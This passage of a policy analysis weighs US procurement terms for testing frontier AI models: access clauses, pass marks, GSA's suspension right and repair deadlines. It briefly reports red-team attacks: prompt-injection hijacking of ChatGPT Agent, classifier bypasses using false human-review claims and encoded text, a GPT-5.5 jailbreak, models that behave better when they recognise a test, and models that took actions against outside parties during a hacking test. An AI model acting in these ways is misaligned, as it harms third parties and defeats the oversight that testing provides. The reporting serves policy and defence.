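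The government might still have good reason to refuse. It may not want to reward a company that endangers the public, and it often uses contracts to pursue aims beyond the purchase itself, as Executive Order 14398 does with diversity programmes. But this is regulation through purchasing, and its supporters have to defend it as regulation, because a buyer's right to refuse a bad product doesn't include a right to tell the manufacturer what to sell to other people.

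A pass mark also doesn't require the same test for every purchase. An office buying software to summarise public comments, for example, gains little protection from a bioweapons test. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a 2024 paper from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends matching the amount of checking to the system's risk, because audits are expensive. Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* urges GSA to keep compulsory terms few and ask only for what agencies need.

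### A reason to fix faults early

If a company knows it will lose a contract when its model fails a test, it has a reason to run similar tests itself and fix the problems it finds. Publishing the results can have the same effect by embarrassing the company, but the threat of losing a contract works even when the results are secret.

The leading developers want federal business. A June 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that they were already federal suppliers and had all watched what happened to Anthropic when it fell out with the Defense Department. The author argued that in such a market, the customer's preferences can become contract requirements.

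How much a developer would lose is less clear. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering models to agencies for $1 a year. Losing a $1 deal would cost a developer almost nothing at first, but the developer would miss the chance to get thousands of officials used to its product before the price goes up. That chance may matter much more to some companies than to others.

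The developer also has to know what standard its model must meet, which a classified threshold like the one in Executive Order 14409 would prevent. Carson's plan for public methods and benchmarks would work better in this respect if CAISI also published the passing score.

A developer can retrain a model that complies too readily with dangerous requests, or put a filter in front of it. Hacking ability is harder to remove because it depends on the programming skill that customers are paying for. A pass mark based on what the model can do without safeguards might leave the developer no way to pass except by making the product worse. If the mark applies to the version with safeguards, the developer can pass by strengthening them.

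### Buying a model after a bad result

Officials who buy a model after the government's own testers have warned against it will have trouble explaining their decision. The history of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that this trouble can be serious but may make little difference.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the NSA found security concerns with Grok in a classified review in November 2024 and did not find them with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon, but it still gave xAI one of its $200 million contracts in July 2025. A GSA team later reported that Grok had a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", and people who had tested it for the government said it was unusually easy to corrupt with manipulated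 data. In February 2026, xAI and the Pentagon reached a deal to use Grok on classified systems.

GSA treated the sale and the use of Grok as separate matters. GSA (2025) announced an agreement in September 2025 that let agencies buy Grok, but FedScoop found that it was missing from USAi. The Wall Street Journal reported five months later that Grok was still missing, largely because of safety concerns, although officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site.

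Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary asking whether the department had made xAI address the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and whether it had put Grok through the usual testing for defence purchases. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* noted that the administration had gone ahead despite the warnings. The group had already written to the White House budget office three times asking for a government-wide ban. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, writing about Grok's sexualised images of women and children, argued that responsible governments cannot keep deploying a system that causes severe and foreseeable harm.

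Supporters of a pass-fail condition see this as the reason to make the pass mark binding. The testers' warnings reached senior officials, and the Pentagon bought the model anyway. An access-only clause would not have stopped the purchase, because the government already had access.

Grok is an imperfect example because nobody had set a pass mark, so it had received bad reviews but had not formally failed. Some of the objections concerned its suitability for government work, and a safety test for cyber or biological weapons might have missed them. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials found Grok good at imitating an enemy, which is useful in war games. A model that goes along with hostile instructions may be a convincing opponent in an exercise but a terrible assistant for somebody handling classified files. A complete ban would have prevented both uses.

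### Fit for release and fit for government use

Carson's greenlight would use a judgment about public release to decide what agencies can buy, but a model can be fit for public release and unfit for agency use, or the reverse.

Gizmodo reports that while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, it gave the model to selected companies, organisations and governments so that they could test and strengthen their defences. If federal contracts had required models to be cleared for public release, agencies could not have bought a tool especially useful for protecting their networks. Sexton allows for such cases by proposing staged releases, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. A contract could also allow for them by requiring the model to be safe for the particular users and network involved.

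A closed network reduces the danger but does not remove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos even though it was not on general release. Restricting access also does not fix faults in the model itself. If manipulated data can corrupt the model's answers, putting it on a classified network may make matters worse, because the decisions that depend on it are more important.

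The opposite mismatch may be more common. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf looked at public information about four commercial models in new Defense Department projects and argued that they would probably not meet the usual defence standards for systems that support critical military work. A chatbot that sometimes invents an answer may be acceptable to the public but a bad choice for planning a supply convoy under fire. The department would learn very little about a model's fitness for such work from its approval for release.

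A pass-fail condition would be easier to defend if it applied to a particular use:

> The Contractor shall not supply, and the agency shall not use, a frontier model for any purpose listed in the solicitation unless the model, tested with the safeguards supplied to the agency, has met the solicitation's test standard for that purpose. Failure for one purpose shall not bar use for another or restrict the developer's sales to other customers.

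Under this clause, an agency could use Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses even if Anthropic kept the model from the public. If Grok passed the test for war games but failed the test for classified files, the Pentagon could use it in war games and keep it away from the files. A developer could launch a model without breaching the contract, even if the model had failed every test.

That last result would disappoint Carson, who wanted contracts to discourage dangerous public releases. The narrower clause gives up that aim but has a firmer basis in the buyer's right to refuse. It also makes more work for agencies, which have to decide what good performance means for each purpose before asking for bids. The March 2026 agreement between CAISI and GSA may make that easier, though its announcement did not include a pass mark.

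## Contract terms between access and a pass mark

An agency may want more than testing access without letting one bad test result decide the purchase. It can give tested models a better rating, set the developer a deadline for fixing a fault, or keep the right to switch the model off. GSA's new AI clause already includes such a right, although the tests it provides for are the government's own checks on products it is buying.

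### Required or rewarded

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, describes two ways an agency could use frontier-model testing to choose a supplier. The agency could make testing a floor, which is a condition every bidder must meet, or a discriminator, which is a scored factor.

An agency could set a floor that requires only testing access, without a pass mark. A scored factor could likewise reward either taking part in testing or passing. Tillipman's version rewards taking part, so a developer could earn full credit for submitting a model that then failed.

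Tillipman argues that a scored factor is often more powerful at first than a floor, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a requirement, and that a scored factor can later become a floor. The main precedent is FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later got its own statute. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors became a requirement in a similar way.

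FedRAMP is good evidence that an optional process can become compulsory. It is weaker evidence that access would turn into a pass mark, because FedRAMP's purpose from the beginning was to authorise products that satisfied a reviewer. An agency that gives credit for taking part in CAISI's tests might later require participation without ever setting a minimum score.

Credit for taking part would also do little to distinguish between the leading developers, because all five companies with CAISI agreements could claim it. A smaller developer without an agreement would start every competition against them at a disadvantage, and CAISI may not have the staff to test everyone who asks.

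### Three routes to a requirement

Congress, the President or individual contracts could make testing compulsory for federal suppliers. Tillipman ranks these routes from most to least formal and visible.

Congress has a template in section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The law doesn't regulate sales to anyone else, but vendors that wanted federal business had to document that their products complied. Other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two versions. A law on frontier testing might change what other customers get less reliably. Developers already reduce or remove safeguards for CAISI's testers, so they could probably also give the government a more tightly guarded model than everyone else gets.

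The President can issue an executive order that officials then turn into contract terms. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". That December, the budget office told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring. By June 2026, some agencies had written the principles into contracts, according to Tillipman. Executive Order 14409 did not start a similar process for frontier testing, but a later order could.

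A contracting officer can also act without any new policy, by adding participation in testing to the scoring criteria of a single solicitation. The officer can also consider participation when deciding whether a bidder is responsible, if it is relevant to the company's capability, controls, security or performance. Tillipman expects agencies to rely on a central assessment because they generally can't test a frontier model themselves, and none wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major cyber incident. Outsiders would struggle to see this happening, since the terms would be spread across thousands of documents.

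Tillipman argues that contractors rarely give up the government as a customer but do fight over the terms. She recalls that the draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government 90 days of access to a model. After phone calls from technology leaders reportedly derailed the first signing ceremony, Trump signed a version that gave it 30 days.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA published drafts of its AI clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final version that autumn as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys a product with a large language model as a material feature and uses it to process government data. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

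In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop reporter Will (2026) quotes the main testing term, under which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM", covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private companies that might borrow from the clause, explains that the government can run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has configured it for its users. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools.

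In the March draft, GSA treated those benchmarks as government data that it had no duty to disclose. The agency could share the results to help the contractor make repairs, but did not have to. A contractor could therefore have learned that its product had failed without seeing the questions.

GSA changed the suspension term more than the testing term. The March and June drafts let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". This implied that a suspension required a fault and would end once the contractor fixed it, though the government would presumably decide what counted as satisfactory. The final version, as Will quotes it, is much broader: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." An agency could use this right after an alarming CAISI result, even if the product had passed the agency's own tests. The sentence doesn't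 require the agency to suspend use after such a result, or to resume use once the developer has repaired the model.

The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same duty covers changes that materially increase biased output or make the model perform worse or answer less truthfully. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't advance warning. If a developer loosened a filter on 1 May and the contractor noticed on 20 May, the agency might not hear about it until 27 May. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects.

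Another term is meant to let an agency check that a new model still does the agency's work. Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This testing window counts back from the old model's retirement, not the successor's release, so the public may have been using the successor for months by then.

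The March draft contains no reference to CAISI or to testing before public release. Will's quotations from the final clause, Zava's summary and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* contain none either. On that evidence, the clause gives the government considerable power over a product it is using but no right to examine a model before its public release.

GSA's final clause requires less of contractors than the drafts did and gives the agency more freedom to suspend. Contractors now need only use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the unbiased AI principles. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.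 The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

Civil liberties groups worried about how officials would use the remaining discretion. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but could not tell what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement, but thought it still left a little room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The suspension right adds to that room, because an official who disliked a model's politics could order an assessment and switch the model off under the same clause that covers dangerous faults. An agency that wants to suspend models over security tests would do better to name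 those tests in the contract.

### Eligibility and termination

Some agencies already impose heavier consequences for violating AI terms, though not for terms on frontier testing. Tillipman describes an Energy Department acquisition letter that treats compliance with the unbiased AI principles as "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment. Contracting officers must include an AI clause in applicable solicitations and contracts, and a contractor that doesn't comply may lose the contract.

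The word "material" matters because the False Claims Act punishes a false statement only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. A court need not accept the label, but the letter gives contractors clear notice of what the department considers material. The department could use the same form for testing. If it made CAISI access material to eligibility, contractors would have to provide only access, with serious penalties for lying about it. Making a passing result material would mean that a model without one could not receive an award.

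A national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which the administration issued within days of Executive Order 14409, covers contracts that agencies have already signed. According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor, so a software firm could lose its contract because of the conduct of the developer whose model it uses.

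A term like this fits refusals to give access better than failed tests. One failed test is hardly a pattern, and a developer that submits a model that does badly has not necessarily done anything wrong. But a developer that promises access and then withholds three models in a row from CAISI has shown a pattern of conduct, whatever the models can do.

### One failed test under five terms

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to the public on 1 March and has also offered it to an agency that will choose a supplier on 16 March. CAISI receives the model in early February and tests the version that customers will get. Testers posing as ordinary users ask it 100 times for help breaking into a company's network. The agency would accept working attack code in no more than five of the replies, and CAISI finds it in 30. The consequences depend on the contract term:

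| Contract term | Award on 16 March | Agency's use | Public release on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | The result does not affect the bid | The agency may run the model, or end the contract for convenience | Goes ahead |
| Scored factor, based on the result | The bid loses points but can still win | No added limit if the bid wins | Goes ahead |
| Repair by a set date | The bid can win if the developer accepts the deadline | Allowed until the deadline, then only if the model passes a new test | Goes ahead, perhaps with the fault |
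| Right to suspend use | The bid can win | The agency may switch the model off but need not | Goes ahead |
| Bar on award | The bid cannot win with this model | None under this contract; other agencies may still use the model | Goes ahead |

The model reaches the public on 1 March in every case, because each term governs only the agency's purchase.

The effect of a scored factor depends on its weight. If testing is worth 10 points out of 100, the failed model loses at most 10, so it still wins if it leads its nearest rival by 11 on price and quality. If testing is worth 40 points, the model probably has no chance. An agency could therefore make a heavily weighted factor work almost like a pass mark while telling bidders that nothing was compulsory. If the agency scored only participation, however, the developer would get every point despite the 30 failures.

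A repair term gives the developer a chance to fix the fault while keeping the contract. GSA has used parts of this approach elsewhere. Crowell & Moring reports that under the June draft of the AI clause, a contractor would have had to pay for removing a system only if it had received specific written notice of a violation of the unbiased AI principles and failed to correct it. The government would also have had to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding. In the final clause, GSA capped the contractor's removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

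GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) also provides for temporary suspension when a product poses a supply-chain risk, such as foreign control of a supplier. The product may come off sale during an investigation or corrective action. If the company can't reduce the risk, the contracting officer can remove the product, decline to extend the contract or terminate it. Removing one product is often enough, and it lets the agency keep buying the company's other products.

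In the example, the agency could award the contract on 16 March, give the developer 30 days to strengthen the safeguards and keep the model switched off in the meantime. CAISI would then retest it. If attack code appeared in three of 100 replies, the agency could start using the model. If it appeared in 12, the developer would have to supply another model or lose the contract. The second test should use new questions, since a developer that knew the old ones could block those and little else. Tillipman similarly warns that developers would game frontier benchmarks almost immediately if the government revealed the prompts. CAISI should also check that the stronger safeguards still let the agency's security staff do legitimate work.

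A bar on award has the harshest effect before the contract is awarded, but it may do nothing if the model passes and a later update weakens its safeguards. A right to suspend use covers that update, provided that someone tests the updated model and an official is willing to act. An agency could combine the terms by giving credit for a good result before award and reserving the right to suspend use afterwards, with a deadline for repair once it does.

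### Models sold through an integrator

A testing condition is harder to apply if the agency buys from an integrator, a company that builds the developer's model into its own product, such as a tool for reviewing grant applications. The integrator signs the federal contract, so the condition would need a flow-down clause to reach the developer, requiring the integrator to include the same condition in its own contract with the developer.

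GSA's June draft relied heavily on flow-down. It sorted companies into four roles, from the model's developer to the provider of the finished service, and gave each role its own duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, noted that these duties would reach companies that might not be party to the main contract. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association for government contractors, objected to what it called unworkable obligations for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. PSC (2026) also asked GSA to phase in the clause. Companies including Microsoft and Palantir raised objections too, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

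Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, proposed a different principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA moved a long way towards this in the final clause, where flow-down applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors.

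This rule is sensible for protecting data, but it would leave a gap if used for a testing condition. If the integrator runs the grant tool on its own servers, the applications may never reach the developer, so GSA's flow-down would not cover the developer, even though only the developer can give CAISI the next model before release. A testing condition has to apply to whoever developed the model, which is what Nvidia wanted GSA to avoid.

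The Energy Department's AI clause comes closer, because it applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a term, Tillipman expects contractors to pass requirements on, since a supplier's failure could make their own certifications to the government false. They can do this through subcontracts, reseller agreements or the terms on which a developer lets other companies connect to its model. A developer could therefore face federal requirements without signing a federal contract.

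A large cloud company can negotiate CAISI access with a frontier developer, but a firm with 20 employees usually has to take the developer's standard terms. If those terms don't include CAISI access, the firm must find another model or not bid on the contract. An agency could help by accepting a developer's existing agreement with CAISI as proof of access, so that integrators would not each have to negotiate their own.

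Open-weight models need another arrangement. An integrator can download one without signing anything with its developer, so there is no contract for flow-down terms to apply to. CAISI can test the published model, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late for testing before release. An agency would have to either accept testing after publication for products built on such models or exclude them.

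A repair deadline also has to allow for what the integrator controls. The integrator can add a filter to the grant tool or switch to another model, but it can't force the developer to retrain the original. GSA's final clause makes a similar allowance when a third party decides to retire a model. According to Zava, the contractor has five business days after hearing from the provider to notify the government, and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it is available. For a failed safeguard test, the contract could let the integrator meet the deadline with its own filter or a different model, as long as the finished product passes. The agency would have a safer grant tool, but the developer could keep selling the unchanged model to everyone else.

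## Whether access without consequences changes what developers do

If a contract required only testing access, a developer could learn that its model is dangerous and change nothing. The closest evidence on whether developers would do that comes from the voluntary agreements, which also have no publicly known penalty for a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of fixing faults that the testers found.

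### Repairs after government tests

The fastest known repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and kept testing it after the launch in July 2025. The testers found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which feeds the AI hostile instructions, and succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

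In a longer project with OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began trying in May 2025 to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unfinished versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI doesn't say how long any single fault took to fix, but the two teams met about once a week through both launches. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that outside testers exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. According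 to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger by the end. Anyone developing a new attack would have set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several early versions of the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found they could get a harmful request past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. Another attack disguised harmful conversations in a code that the classifiers couldn't read. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company responded by rebuilding the structure of its safeguards, since a patch would have left similar attacks open. The testers found some of these faults before release and some afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say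 how long the repairs took, and it was still working on the most recent attack when it published the account.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI has published some evidence of its own in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The comparison also covers only two models and can't separate the effect of government testing from that of work developers would have done anyway.

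Developers do repair faults without the threat of losing a contract. But OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to fix ChatGPT Agent quickly, because the flaw exposed its own customers. A model that helps someone attack a third party's network does less direct damage to the developer's business.

### GPT-5.5 and an unchecked repair

Both institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch in 2026. The model completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's safety report on the model. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once someone had given it a way in.

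OpenAI was relying on safeguards to keep that ability away from criminals. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of making a model ignore its rules), and it worked on every request OpenAI had marked as malicious. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The final version may have fixed the flaw, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well it held up.

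An access-only contract might not have helped, since OpenAI had already given access and responded to the finding. The missing step was a second test, like the one in a repair term, with the repaired version correctly set up. In *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI has since described a similar routine for its next model. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, reduces the risk and tests again, but that leaves the developer checking its own repair.

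In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test that began on 25 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions aimed at outside parties, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake identities online. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI responded by announcing changes to testing practice, including better monitoring and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Those changes should make the next test safer, but they don't reduce the models' tendency to act against outside parties.

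Grok's history is less encouraging, because nobody has publicly shown that xAI dealt with the NSA's security concerns before the Pentagon bought the model.

### What the public record leaves out

The two companies' posts describe a few successes, while NIST had counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026. Nobody outside the agreements can tell whether the developers fixed nearly all the other problems found or ignored most of them. Both posts were also good publicity for the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues more generally that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and which results become public.

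These developers had also volunteered. A company that joins a testing programme to get help finding faults will probably act on more of the results than one that joins because a contract requires it. The record may therefore make compulsory access look more effective than it would be. It may also miss some faults, since some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

A much larger count is less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and independent testers and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy,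 and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that developers acted on, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the outside tester, would count as having no documented response. Many of the evaluators also lacked CAISI's level of access and its working relationship with developers. But the figure does mean that an agency buying a model usually can't look up whether the developer dealt with a known problem. Belfer Center researchers suggest formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs, as regulators have in other industries. An access-only contract could require a written response to each finding within, say, 14 days, without setting a pass mark.

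Companies can also gradually drop voluntary practices. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols. A company under pressure to launch could similarly back away from following CAISI's advice.

### What a repair is worth to a developer

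A simple formula helps to show which faults a developer has a financial reason to repair:

> C < (p × L) + R

C is the cost of the repair, including any sales lost while customers wait. L is the penalty for leaving the fault alone, such as the value of a lost contract, and p is the chance of suffering it, which depends on both testers finding the fault and officials acting. R is the reputational damage the developer expects if it does nothing. Under an access-only condition, p × L is close to zero, so the developer's incentive to make the repair comes almost entirely from R.

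Suppose a developer expects its new model to bring in $100 million a week from commercial customers. It also has a federal contract worth $200 million, the most that the Pentagon offered each of four developers in 2025. CAISI finds a fault that would take three weeks of retraining to remove. If the developer loses those three weeks of sales, C is $300 million, not counting engineers' pay.

Under a pass-fail condition with a 50% chance that the developer loses its contract because of the fault, p × L is $100 million, and repairing the fault pays only if R is more than $200 million. Leaving reputation aside, the developer would be $100 million better off launching on time even if it were certain to lose the whole contract, which is worth only two weeks of commercial sales.

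If the developer could block the same attack with a $1 million filter and no delay, a small worry about its reputation would be enough reason to do so, and the pass mark would add almost nothing. In this example, a pass-fail condition changes the decision only for repairs that cost more than R but less than R plus $100 million.

Most of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic have described look like a fairly small burden compared with delaying a launch. They are good evidence that developers will fix a filter when a government tester shows them a flaw in it, but very little evidence of whether a developer would postpone a major release for a month because CAISI advised it to.

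The penalty, L, could be larger than the loss of one contract. A ban on sales to every agency would raise it, as would a rule that made large contractors drop the model from their own products. For a developer selling to agencies at $1 a year, the penalty could be tiny. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a company's staff don't want to cause a disaster, which probably explains some of the repairs.

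### Publication and the June 2026 halt

A contract penalty can cost a developer only its government business, while a damaging report can put off any customer. In the example, the developer has commercial sales of $5.2 billion a year, so a published finding that cut them by 4% would cost it slightly more than the whole federal contract. If CAISI keeps the finding secret, customers can't react to it, and R shrinks to the chance of a leak.

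Publishing a finding puts pressure on a developer only if the finding is embarrassing. A report that a developer left a known hole in its safeguards would worry customers, but a report that its model is unusually good at hacking might attract security firms. OpenAI included UK AISI's high scores for GPT-5.5 in its safety report, next to its assessment of the risks. To create pressure, CAISI would need to publish how well the safeguards worked and whether the developer fixed them, as well as what the model could do.

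There is some evidence that bad publicity changes what developers do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after publicly reported incidents in which models misbehaved, although no contract required them to. However, some of the incidents involved break-ins at real organisations, so the companies may have feared lawsuits or new laws as much as bad publicity. Cotra argues for openness for a different reason, which is that nobody can develop good safety standards from evidence that only a few insiders have seen.

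On 9 June 2026, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

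Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security holes in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them. He supported the administration's aim of protecting critical infrastructure and did not ask for the release of dangerous details.

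The halt was not complete. On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment covered only hacking, while CAISI's report on an earlier Moonshot model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, had also covered software engineering, science and mathematics.

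In August the House Democrat Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre's latest work on Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. At the end of October the centre's partnership with the company Scale produced a benchmark for chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies can use a benchmark to test models, but publishing one doesn't assess any developer's product. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). There has been no public sign since then that it has resumed assessing American frontier models.

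As a result, CAISI has publicly criticised only Chinese developers since June, and they have little or no federal business to lose. Its findings on the government's own suppliers stay private. Under an access-only contract, those suppliers would now face no penalty and little publicity.

A contract could partly solve this problem by requiring the developer to publish a summary of CAISI's findings and its own response. The summary would have to leave out anything that would help an attacker, and it could wait until the developer had fixed the problems found. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days before they publish a flaw. Readers would also need to know what CAISI had tested for. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, argued that CAISI has to define and publish this. If officials classified the findings, a contract clause could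 not make them public.

### Cybersecurity, weapons and crash tests

The government has relied on suppliers to assess themselves before. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years the department mostly let them grade their own compliance. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

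The Pentagon's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to enter contracts in November 2025. Many suppliers will need an outside assessor to confirm that they comply, but some can still assess themselves. A supplier that needs middle-level certification can get conditional approval with a score of 88 out of 110, and then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps.

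An access-only condition is stronger than the old system because CAISI runs its own tests and doesn't have to rely on the developer's. A closer parallel is the consultant's report that privately gave MORSECORP a terrible result. The company left its official score unchanged for 11 months, until well after investigators had become involved. One company that ended up in a fraud case can't represent all the others. CMMC is also too new to show whether certification prevents break-ins.

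Weapons testing comes closer to an access-only condition. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to find out whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. A major programme can't move beyond low-rate production until the office has reported to the Defense Secretary and Congress, but a bad report doesn't stop the programme. In its report for 2019, the office counted 873 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35 fighter, 13 of them in the most serious category. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft under low-rate production.

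Whether bad test results end a programme depends on what the people in charge choose to do with them. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after disappointing tests, when the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. Senior officials can also weaken the testers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

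The Pentagon has far more power over Lockheed Martin than over an AI developer. It is the main customer for the F-35, and Lockheed can't sell the jet abroad without the government's permission. If test reports have only an uneven effect on such a dependent supplier, an agency shouldn't expect too much from a private report to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

Publicity can change products without a legal pass mark, as crash ratings show. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only a quarter of a car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, just three earned one of the top two ratings. By the middle of 2016, 13 carmakers had made expensive structural changes to 97 vehicles, though no regulator had ordered them to. Nearly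 three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating.

Carmakers also learned to build for the test. In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs with the top rating on the passenger's side, and only one did well enough to earn the top rating there too. AI developers could do the same if they knew which attacks CAISI would report on.

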